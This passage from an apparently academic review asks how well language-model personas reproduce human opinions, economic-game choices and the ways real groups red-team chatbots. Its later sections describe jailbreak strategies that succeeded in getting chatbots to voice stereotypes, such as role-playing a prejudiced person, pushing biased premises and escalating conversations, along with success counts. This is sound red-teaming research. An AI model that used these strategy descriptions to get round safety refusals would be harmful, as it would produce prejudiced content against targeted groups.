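Wang and colleagues attribute the outsider's voice to the training text, in which, as described earlier, outsiders write many of the passages that name a group. They suggest this also explains the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race, leaving others to do it.

One study tested this explanation by replacing identity labels with names. Authors' names often appear beside what they wrote, so a name typical of Black women should draw on more text by Black women than the label "Black woman" does. For Black men and Black women, names usually brought the simulated answers closer to what members of the group said, but a gap remained and there were exceptions. Names made less difference for White men and White women. The result supports the explanation, but the test covered only four groups and used two names for each.

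### Answers that follow the persona too closely

A second explanation concerns how models use the details in a prompt. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated people from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 facts about one respondent: country, nine facts about circumstances such as age and education, and 21 about personal values. Two models answered 15 questions as each person. The researchers then measured how well the 31 facts predicted the answers, taking the variance of the real answers as 1:

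| | Variance the persona explains | Variance left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

This split is like the earlier one but uses detailed profiles instead of groups. Because every figure is on the same scale, it shows the two errors separately. The simulation exaggerates differences between people with different profiles and understates differences between people with the same profile.

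Real answers contain some unpredictable noise, because people misread questions or change their minds. Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise could explain the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

Suchecki and Florès found that the models' answers depended on a single trait about as much as people's did. The most important fact about a person contributed 36 per cent of the explained variance for people, 34 per cent for Gemini and 36 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The models differed from people in which facts mattered and how much, giving great weight to facts that resembled the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, for example, "caring for nature" contributed 62 per cent of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25 per cent in people's, for whom country mattered more.

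Answers about whether children should learn obedience varied more between personas than they did among all the real people. The models understated the variation in political interest. A fifth of the real respondents were not at all interested, compared with one in a thousand simulated ones. The same model can therefore exaggerate differences on one question and shrink them on another, as Ratto also found.

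Leaving out the most influential facts doesn't restore human variety. When the researchers removed the top three facts for each question from GPT-5-mini's prompts, the variance that the persona explained fell by about half. But the answers became more uniform, and the share that went to the most common option rose from 45 to 55 per cent.

If attacks work the same way, the person who writes the prompt strongly influences the result. Describing a dock worker as "suspicious of management" might lead the model to produce mostly attacks about management, while an equally accurate description of the same man might lead to quite different ones.

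### Describing without sampling

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the first stage of training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the word that actually comes next. This can't be the whole explanation, because that stage favours the right amount of variety, at least in principle. If 70 per cent of writers continue a sentence one way and 30 per cent another, a model scores best by giving the two continuations those probabilities, rather than giving all the probability to the more common one.

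Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, attributed more of the problem to instruction tuning. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to write down the distribution instead, it gave 70 and 30.

They then compared three small models with their untuned versions on five such tasks. The average total variation distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo-2, it rose at every stage of tuning, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. A version of Qwen with extra training on other text, mostly code, did no worse than the original. Even the untuned models failed some of the tasks, so tuning seems to worsen an existing weakness.

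The same thing happens with opinions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 personas, each with six demographic details. The distance between the combined answers and the real ones was 0.46. When the researchers dropped the personas and asked the model once what percentage of people would choose each option, the distance was 0.22. They also repeated some persona prompts 50 times, and in 57 per cent of cases the answer never changed.

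Six demographic details fit thousands of people who disagree with each other, but the simulation gives all of them the same answer. A real person also tends to repeat an answer, so repetition is a fault here only because one persona represents many people. Asking again recovers little of their disagreement. When Suchecki and Florès asked the same personas the same questions three times, the variance between runs was only 12 per cent of the variance among real people that the persona left unexplained. A hundred attacks from one dock-worker prompt may therefore resemble the attacks of one dock worker more than those of a hundred different dock workers.

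### Twins built from 500 answers

A thin persona forces the model to guess, so an obvious response is to supply more information. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave this idea a thorough test. Their twins are the ones whose answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of their humans. Each twin was a copy of GPT-4.1 with one person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. The researchers ran 19 new studies on the same people and their twins, and compared the twins with simulations that had less information:

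| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale, and random guessing scores 0.629. The extra answers helped the model rank people against each other but hardly improved its guesses about individuals.

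Peng and colleagues identify five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people the twins simulated (0.252).

The second is stereotyping. The twins were even closer to simulations given only demographic facts (0.132), which the researchers take as a sign that the twins rely too much on demographics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both simulations used the same model and the same demographic facts and would resemble each other anyway. The comparison doesn't show that the twins exaggerated real differences between groups.

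The third distortion is uneven representation. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The fourth is ideological bias. Twins' answers showed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than the answers of the people they simulated, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. The fifth is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. The last two could matter a good deal in red-teaming, because a simulated attacker might show more trust in technology and far more knowledge of it than the person it represents.

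The weak correlation is only partly due to the language model. A conventional statistical model trained on the same personal data, plus up to 650 people's answers to each new question, had a correlation below 0.29. Five hundred answers about a person may not contain enough information to predict their answer to a new question.

### What the remedies fix

Richer personas add variety. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) studied attitudes to retirement and found that agents built from survey answers varied more than agents built from demographics on all four scales. But the added variety may not reflect how the real people differ. Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave three models the life histories of 100 people from a long-running British survey, which brought the variety within groups closer to the human level. Replacing each person's life events with random ones still produced between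 64 and 89 per cent of that improvement. The researchers' own system, which also trains a small add-on to the model for each person, did better than either method but still did not match the human level. Simply telling the models to avoid stereotypes made the variety within groups less realistic in two of the three.

Identifying a persona by a name instead of a group label can make it sound less like an outsider's imitation. This doesn't help with groups that names don't reveal, such as deaf teenagers or retired dock workers.

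Raising a model's temperature setting makes less probable words more likely to appear, but it mostly adds noise. When Wang and colleagues raised it for GPT-4, the text became nonsense before its meaning varied as much as that of human answers. Jang and colleagues explain that if one option is e¹⁴ times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is e^(14/T) times as probable at temperature T. A split of 70 to 30 would therefore require a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2. Peng and colleagues got their best correlation, 0.23, at temperature 0.

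Varying the prompt works better. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, rephrased the questions and moved the persona description, which cut the distance to Pew's results from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real ones more closely, so the added variety was not only noise.

If the aim is to collect many different ideas, demographic personas may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found that personas with random hobbies and pets, or with star signs, produced at least as wide a range of responses as personas defined by race, gender or age. This is useful for the novelty claim, but a developer who generates attacks with star-sign personas can't label them as coming from different communities.

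Asking for the whole distribution gave the lowest distance on the Pew questions, 0.22, and *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models also describe particular groups better than they simulate them. A developer could ask a model what share of dock workers would open with each strategy category, then use a random-number generator to assign openings to simulated attackers in those proportions. This could reduce flattening in the first move, but later moves would need separate estimates for each event that could follow it. The distance of 0.22 also comes from questions that Pew had already put to thousands of people. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check such a description for a population that has no human data.

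## Economic games: from stated opinions to strategic choices

In an economic game, players earn money based on their own choices and those of other players. Games resemble attacks on a chatbot more than surveys do, because someone trying to trick a chatbot has to guess how it will respond, just as a player has to guess what an opponent will do. In games with several rounds, players also see what one choice earned before making the next, much as an attacker reads a refusal before trying again.

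Many of the best-known economic games have only one round, so they test a player's guess but not how the player reacts if it fails. Psychologists study that reaction with tasks in which people choose repeatedly between the same few options and learn from the results.

### Early replications

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) introduced Turing experiments, which test whether a model can reproduce the results of a whole sample of people, rather than pass for one person as in Alan Turing's original test. The researchers gave GPT models the written record of an experiment, with a participant's name filled in, and had them write what the participant did.

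In one experiment, Aher and colleagues simulated the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually turn down very unfair ones. The simulation used 10,000 pairs of players who differed only in title and surname. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers about equally often. The largest model tested on this game followed the human pattern closely, accepting almost every offer of $5 or more and few of $1 or less.

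The players' names also affected acceptance rates. Simulated women accepted $2 from a man about 20 per cent of the time, while simulated men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 per cent of the time. Experiments with real people have found gender differences in this game, though not consistently, so the 40-point gap may well be exaggerated. The overall acceptance rates looked right despite this gap.

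Aher and colleagues also simulated Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which an experimenter orders participants to give someone what they believe are increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 obeyed to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so the researchers also wrote a new scenario of the same kind.

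Aher and colleagues' simulation failed when they asked for numerical estimates, such as the melting point of aluminium. Crowds of people often estimate such quantities well because their individual errors cancel out. With one of the newer models, most simulated participants gave the exact answer to all ten questions. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from training models to be truthful. Peng and colleagues' digital twins had much the same fault.

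In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) proposed a wider use for such simulations. Economists have long reasoned about *Homo economicus*, an imaginary person who rationally pursues his own interests. The paper's counterpart, *Homo silicus*, is a language model that a researcher gives money, information and preferences and then observes in a scenario. The paper's 2026 revision reports that reruns of several experiments, including well-known ones on fairness and preference for the status quo, gave results qualitatively similar to the originals. Qualitative similarity is a weaker standard than matching how often people make each choice. All three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations.

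### The 11–20 game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game for measuring how many steps ahead people think. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

The obvious request is 20, the most a player can get for certain. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which would earn 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player requests 20, and a level-k player requests 20 − k, the best reply to a player of level k − 1.

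This chain of replies never settles, because the best reply to 11 is to go back to 20. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only one in which both players use the same strategy has them choosing at random, with probabilities that make every number they use equally profitable. Requesting 20 always earns 20. If p₂₀ is the probability that the opponent requests 20, then requesting 19 earns the same on average when

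19 + 20p₂₀ = 20

which makes p₂₀ 5 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for 19, 15 for 18, 20 for 17 and 25 for 16, leaving 25 per cent for 15.

Arad and Rubinstein had economics students at Tel Aviv University play for real money. They also tested two variants. In the cycle version, a player who requests 20 gets the bonus if the other requests 11. In the costless version, every number below 20 guarantees 17 shekels, so choosing a lower number costs nothing extra. The table gives the percentage who chose each number, along with GPT-4's choices from a later study:

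| | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, original game | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students, original game | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Students, cycle version | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Students, costless version | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| GPT-4, all three versions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the original game, 74 per cent of the students requested 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice as one to three steps of reasoning. Those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, so a low number isn't good evidence of deep thought. The most popular request, 17, was also the best one given what the other students chose, with an average payoff of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels, compared with 20.2 for requesting 19.

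In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models from early 2024 play the original game 1,000 times each. Of the more advanced models, all except GPT-3.5 mostly requested 19 or 20. GPT-4 requested 19 every time, so its choices had a total variation distance of 0.88 from the students' choices. GPT-3.5's choices varied more than the students' did, but its explanations often got the rules wrong.

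GPT-4 also requested 19 every time in both variants. Its distance from the students fell to 0.53 in the cycle version and 0.60 in the costless one, but only because the students moved towards 19. A researcher who tested only the cycle version would find a mediocre match and miss the bigger problem that changing the rules had no effect on the model. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing simulated and real attackers on a single chatbot. If the developer then changed how the chatbot refuses, real attackers might change their approach while the simulated ones did not.

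Arad and Rubinstein report that students' mix of 17, 18 and 19 changed significantly in the costless version, with requests for 19 rising from 12 to 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet also moved towards 19, but much further. Gao and colleagues say that people's choices don't change significantly in this version, and they are too harsh in treating the models' large shifts as a departure from human behaviour.

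Gao and colleagues had 143 Americans play the game and recorded eight facts about each, including age, education and religion. The Americans generally reasoned fewer steps ahead than the Israeli students. Giving the models these profiles as personas did not make their choices more varied or closer to the human ones.

Details that should have been irrelevant changed the results. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in Chinese than in English, and telling GPT-3.5 to play as a "rational" or a "human" player changed its choices considerably. Claude 3 Sonnet nearly always requested 20 in April 2024 (average 19.99) but nearly always requested 19 in October (average 19.03). A developer who simulated Hausa speakers in Hausa and teachers in English might therefore find a difference between the groups that comes from the prompt's language.

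Showing the models human answers was more effective. With three example answers, they mostly copied the examples. Giving Arad and Rubinstein's paper to GPT-4 brought its choices closer to the students', but the difference was still significant. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a reconstruction of the 108 students' answers produced a distribution that the researchers couldn't distinguish from the human one. This test compared the model with the same answers it had been trained on. As with Park and colleagues' long interviews, this approach requires the kind of human data that simulation is supposed to replace.

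These models are now old, and current ones may be less likely to misread the rules. But better reasoning alone wouldn't make their requests match the students'. A model that worked out the best request against the students would ask for 17 every time, while 68 per cent of the students asked for something else.

Memorization may explain why models did better on more famous games. In the beauty contest, players pick a number and try to come closest to two thirds of the average. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in this game. When Gao and colleagues asked models to state its rules, the models were correct 75 to 100 per cent of the time. They were almost never correct when asked for the rules of the 11–20 game.

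### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from a much larger set of experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical experiment of this kind, some people read one message, others read another, and the researchers compare their answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate people in each condition and calculated the differences between conditions from the simulated answers.

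The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. In an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. It also did well on studies that weren't public when its training data ended, so memory can't explain the whole result. This success matters for attacks because the effects measure how people's responses change when their circumstances change.

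However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, by about a factor of two according to a commentary on the study by Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. A high correlation doesn't rule this out. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Bickley also notes that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. On a second collection of 15 very large studies, with 606 effects, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

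A developer could use such predictions to choose which of several warning messages to test on real people first. Bickley reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) likewise concludes that simulated subjects are unreliable replacements for real ones in experiments, and focuses on ways to use model predictions as a supplement.

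The fidelity claim requires simulations to reproduce interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as well as average effects. If refusals made people give up sooner, that would be a main effect, while refusals discouraging teachers more than dock workers would be an interaction. *The AI interviewer* reports that a separate study by Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to rerun 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Those interactions weren't necessarily between social groups, and interactions are harder to detect in people too. But a simulation that gets the average reaction to a refusal right could easily get the difference between two communities wrong.

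### Training a model on human choices

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model more human by training it on people's choices. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each choice. They call the resulting model Centaur.

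A tenth of the participants in each experiment were held back for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. Each model's score is its average negative log-likelihood, the mean of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities, e^(−score), of 64, 57 and 56 per cent. Centaur also outperformed Llama on some tasks it hadn't trained on, including a familiar task with a new cover story and a set of logic problems.

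Some critics suspect that Centaur learned a shortcut. A model can often predict someone's next choice from their previous ones without using information about the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, cite two studies, each covering four experiments, which reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or left only the past choices. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and found that these models did use information about the task. Across 27 experiments, when they replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with generic text, the models lost 75.7 per cent of what they had learned and did worse than chance.

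On experiments from the training collection, all fourteen models beat the best model that had no training on human choices, but only three beat it on eighteen new experiments. If this drop also occurs in larger models, training on psychology experiments may do little to make a model attack a chatbot as people would, because attacking a chatbot is unlike most of those experiments.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind. A developer who wants to predict what dock workers will try doesn't need such a theory, but without one it is harder to tell when the predictions will stop working.

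### Learning from failure

A model can predict people's choices well and still behave quite differently when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone plays two slot machines 100 times, first the left one 55 times and then the right one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. But a simulated player that starts on the left and follows this rule never switches.

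*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur both on predicting choices and on playing by itself. In one task, the first of two options paid off 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swapped. People usually notice such a change within several rounds and switch. Centaur predicted choices better than the Llama model, but Llama switched more convincingly when playing by itself. Centaur's switching was weak and erratic. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. The test compared Centaur with artificial players following a standard learning rule, so it doesn't measure how far Centaur's behaviour is from that of real people.

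The researchers did use human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, which hadn't trained on this test, kept applying the old rule after a change much more often than people did, and it also abandoned correct rules more often. An attacker with these faults would keep trying role-play long after it had stopped working and would drop promising approaches too soon.

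Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with better results. They used the horizon task, in which people choose between two options, first in four instructed rounds and then in either one or six free ones. With six free choices, it makes sense to try the less familiar option, because there is time to use what one learns. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did.

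Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Its share of good choices also didn't rise over the six rounds as people's did. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Two players can earn the same total while exploring at different times, so the average score is weak evidence of how a search unfolded. This difference in measurement doesn't explain why Binz and colleagues found human-like exploration, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

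Models without a reasoning step also differ from people in when they explore. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tested both on bandit tasks, which involve repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs. People used both directed exploration, which means trying an option because they know little about it, and random exploration, which is closer to noise in their choices. The models relied more on random exploration and less on directed exploration. With four options whose payoffs changed over time, the models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. People explored at a steadier rate, although they were also more likely to repeat their previous choice.

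Letting the models reason before choosing increased directed exploration and improved their results. Some reasoning models, especially Gemini, behaved much like people when payoffs stayed the same, but when payoffs changed, even these models explored more randomly than people and did almost no directed exploration. Attacking a chatbot can resemble either case, because a developer may leave it unchanged for weeks or patch it between attempts.

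One of Centaur's best results concerns differences between individuals. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever paid off last time, while others plan using what they know about how the task works. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's runs included both kinds of player and mixtures of the two, as the human sample did. A model trained on many people's choices can therefore reproduce some of their variety, at least on a task from its training data. But variety alone isn't enough, because when the odds swapped, some of the differences among Centaur's runs were between a player who never adapted and one who seemed to choose at random.

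Most developers would simulate attackers with an ordinary assistant rather than a model like Centaur. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the training that turns a base model into an assistant consistently makes its behaviour less like people's. The effect was larger in newer models, even though their base models had become more human-like. A developer who upgrades to the latest assistant might therefore get a less accurate simulation of human attackers, even if the new model is better at finding attacks.

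### From games to attacks

Inferring from economic games that models will also search for attacks as people do is an example of what *This human study did not involve human subjects* calls a heuristic approach, in which researchers show that a model resembles people in a related setting and then treat its answers as interchangeable with theirs. This is safer when the settings are closely related, but even small differences can matter. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' judgements became significantly less similar to people's, by an amount that varied between models.

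Games, like surveys, give people a short list of options, while attackers have to invent their own. A model that chooses between two slot machines exactly as people do could still come up with attacks that the people it simulates would never think of. But slot-machine tasks may understate how well language models imitate people, because the models were trained on far more conversations than records of people pulling levers. A model might therefore adapt more naturally to a refusal than to a run of losses.

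The problem with the beauty contest could also arise with attacks, because some are much more famous than others. If the training text includes published lists of attacks on chatbots, a simulated attacker might reproduce the popular ones and look convincingly human. A fairer test would use a new target on which the well-known attacks fail.

The students in Tel Aviv could win money, while a model has nothing to gain or lose. It may still be able to simulate people who do. In the ultimatum game, GPT reproduced people's willingness to give up real dollars. But the prompt has to include the stakes, and the model has to have learned how they affect the group being simulated. A teenager who might lose an account and a criminal who might go to prison will probably take different risks from a paid volunteer who has permission to attack. This also limits what developers can learn from human red-teamers,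 since most are paid volunteers.

Fatigue is harder to study with these experiments because the researcher usually decides how many rounds there will be. Participants may get bored and choose carelessly, but they can't show how long they would have continued by choice. Real attackers decide when to stop, and they differ greatly in how many attacks they make. A small minority of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, produced most of the attacks. A simulation that gives every persona the same number of attempts removes that difference.

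## Adversarial search, and what is known of how real groups do it

Adversarial search is the series of observable choices people make when they attack a chatbot. They pick a harm to aim for, such as an insult or a private address, and make an opening move. If the chatbot refuses, they may repeat the move, change it or drop it. If it complies, they may try the same move on another harm. At some point they stop. A faithful simulation of a group would make these choices as the real group does.

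### Search as a policy

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. Members of a group differ, so a group's policy is a set of probabilities:

π_g(a | h) = the probability that a member of group g makes move a next, given the history h

The possible moves are the strategy categories, such as role-play or a plain request, and stopping. The history consists of the chosen harm, the attacker's earlier moves and the chatbot's replies. Before the first move, it contains only the harm, c, which the attacker chooses with probability P(c | g).

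The probability of a complete log also depends on how the chatbot replies:

P(log | g) = P(c | g) × π_g(a₁ | h₁) × ρ(r₁ | h₁, a₁) × π_g(a₂ | h₂) × ρ(r₂ | h₂, a₂) × … × π_g(stop | final history)

Here ρ is the probability that the chatbot gives reply r, and π describes the group. A group's success rate depends on both, so one group may succeed more often than another simply because the chatbot is easier to attack in the first group's language.

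Estimating a full policy, which depends on the whole history of moves and replies, takes far more data than anyone is likely to collect. With six strategy categories and two kinds of reply (refusal or success), there are 12 possible combinations of move and reply, and 12³ = 1,728 possible sequences of three. Researchers can simplify by considering only the latest move and reply, which leaves 12 situations plus the opening. But this treats the tenth refusal the same as the first, so it can't show how patient a group is.

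Suppose two dock workers and two teachers attack a chatbot that refuses plain requests but falls for role-play:

| | 1st move | 2nd move | 3rd move | 4th move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock worker 1 | plain, refused | plain, refused | role-play, worked | role-play, worked |
| Dock worker 2 | plain, refused | role-play, worked | role-play, worked | (stopped) |
| Teacher 1 | role-play, worked | plain, refused | plain, refused | (stopped) |
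| Teacher 2 | role-play, worked | plain, refused | role-play, worked | role-play, worked |

Each group made seven attempts, three plain requests and four role-plays, and four of the seven worked. Counting successes or strategies therefore wouldn't distinguish the groups. But the dock workers opened with a plain request and stopped only after two successes, while the teachers opened with role-play and one of them gave up after two refusals. If the developer began locking accounts after a single refusal, the dock workers would find nothing, but both teachers would still succeed with their first message.

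### Attacks without attackers

Ganguli and colleagues collected much of the data that a study of search needs. Their crowdworkers chose their own topics, wrote down their plan before each attack, and then talked to the chatbot, usually for one to four turns. But the data are anonymous, so nobody can link them to demographic groups.

Even with that connection, most groups would have been too small to compare. Only 115 of the 324 workers answered the demographic survey, of whom 94 were white, ten Black, three Asian and one Hispanic. The researchers could have compared the 54 men with the 60 women, but little else.

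The overall mix of attacks is also hard to interpret. The fifty or so workers who made most of the attacks averaged roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for everyone else, so a prolific worker counts about 22 times as much as an ordinary one in any pooled percentage. If a few of those fifty preferred one strategy, it would appear to be the most popular in the whole group.

Pay also affected how people searched. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one template with a different group and a different letter of the alphabet each time. Since this saved time whether or not the template worked, seeing it repeated in a log doesn't necessarily mean that workers reused it because it worked. Logs of when workers stopped are also ambiguous, since a worker may stop when the money no longer seems worth it.

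The paper informally compares experts with the crowd. When the researchers attacked their own models, they found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, but the crowd's data contained no attacks of this kind. This wasn't an experiment, and the researchers knew the models far better than the workers did. Still, the comparison suggests that what people know about language models can affect which strategies they think of.

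### Attackers matched to the group under attack

Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of STAR's attacks on each group to members of that group. They expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group better than outsiders do, and so to produce attacks closer to those of real malicious users.

When breaking any rule counted as success, members succeeded in 41 per cent of conversations and outsiders in 35 per cent. If the two groups were equally successful, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. When only breaking the rule the attacker was told to target counted, members did slightly worse than outsiders, at 26 per cent against 29.

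These results don't establish that the groups are equal. Calculations from the published p-values show that the first gap is compatible with a range from a one-point disadvantage for members to a 13-point advantage, and the second with a range from a nine-point disadvantage to a three-point advantage. The true uncertainty may be greater, because many conversations came from the same people. So a very large difference in success is unlikely, at least for Americans following detailed instructions, but a moderate one is still possible.

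The researchers didn't compare the strategies that members and outsiders used, but their finding about judgement gives a reason to expect some difference in search. When people rated finished conversations, members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to contradict a prejudiced user. An attacker makes the same kind of judgement after every reply, so someone who finds a flattering stereotype offensive will continue a line of attack that someone else would abandon as a failure.

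### Twenty Koreans and one stereotype

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from KAIST in South Korea, gives the most detailed account of how members of one group search for attacks. Koreans often look down on people who attended universities outside the Seoul area, and have a derogatory word for such universities, *jibangdae*. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of these universities and gave each 45 minutes to make a chatbot express the prejudice. Participants chose a chatbot they knew, usually ChatGPT, and judged for themselves whether each attack had worked.

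They made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. An attempt lasted 6.7 turns on average, though the longest ran to 26. The researchers sorted the attempts into six strategy categories, and one attempt could belong to several:

| Strategy | Attempts | People who used it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the model play a prejudiced person | 37 | 17 | 26 |
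| Get the model to agree with a biased premise | 25 | 14 | 17 |
| Ask for a neutral report of what society thinks | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Set a scene in which someone discriminates | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Push a conversation to become harsher | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Give a context that seems to excuse the request | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Participants worked from a hint card with six strategies, which most of them kept open throughout, so this mix can't be taken as the group's natural one. Five of the six rows come from that card and account for 95 of the 104 labels. The success rates also need careful interpretation. Pushing a conversation further worked every time, probably in part because people do it when the conversation is already going their way.

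Most participants in the study began with stalled conversations and failed prompts, then improved markedly after their first success. They tended to keep the framing that had worked and change the people in it. One participant made eight attacks, including five of the study's 37 role-play attacks, and moved the same prejudice from a job interviewer to an online forum to a blind date. Another ignored the card and looked up attack techniques in the academic literature.

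Participants also drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had asked older students why it was hard to find work in a certain neighbourhood, and they said that parents there wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The participant wondered whether parents really talked like that, and had the chatbot play one. Others kept pressing on a point when a reply produced the unease they remembered from real encounters. In the terms used above, their experience shaped how their next move depended on the history.

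Several participants believed that an outsider couldn't have done this. They may be right, but Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, so nobody knows what graduates of Seoul universities would have done with the same card and 45 minutes. Those graduates might well have thought of job interviews, an obvious setting for anyone who knows the stereotype, but the tutor's scene seems harder for an outsider to invent.

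If insiders and outsiders do differ in this way, a count of strategies could miss it. A coder would label both the tutor's scene and an outsider's job interview as role-play, and conclude that the two people had attacked in the same way. Comparing groups by strategy category is practical, but it leaves out details that may reflect some of what a group knows.

The study doesn't show when members of this group would give up on their own, because sessions were limited to 45 minutes. Fourteen of the 20 participants said that wasn't enough time, while one asked to finish ten minutes early. The participants were also volunteers whom the researchers had selected partly because they reported discomfort about the stereotype. People who aren't bothered by it might attack differently or not at all.

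### What attackers try in general

Studies that don't compare groups can still describe the usual strategies. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on 28 in-depth interviews with people who attack language models and sorts their strategies into five families: language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalising and stratagems. Interviews can identify the strategies people know about, but they are a poor measure of how often people use each one. The interviewees also had no malicious intent, so criminals may use different strategies.

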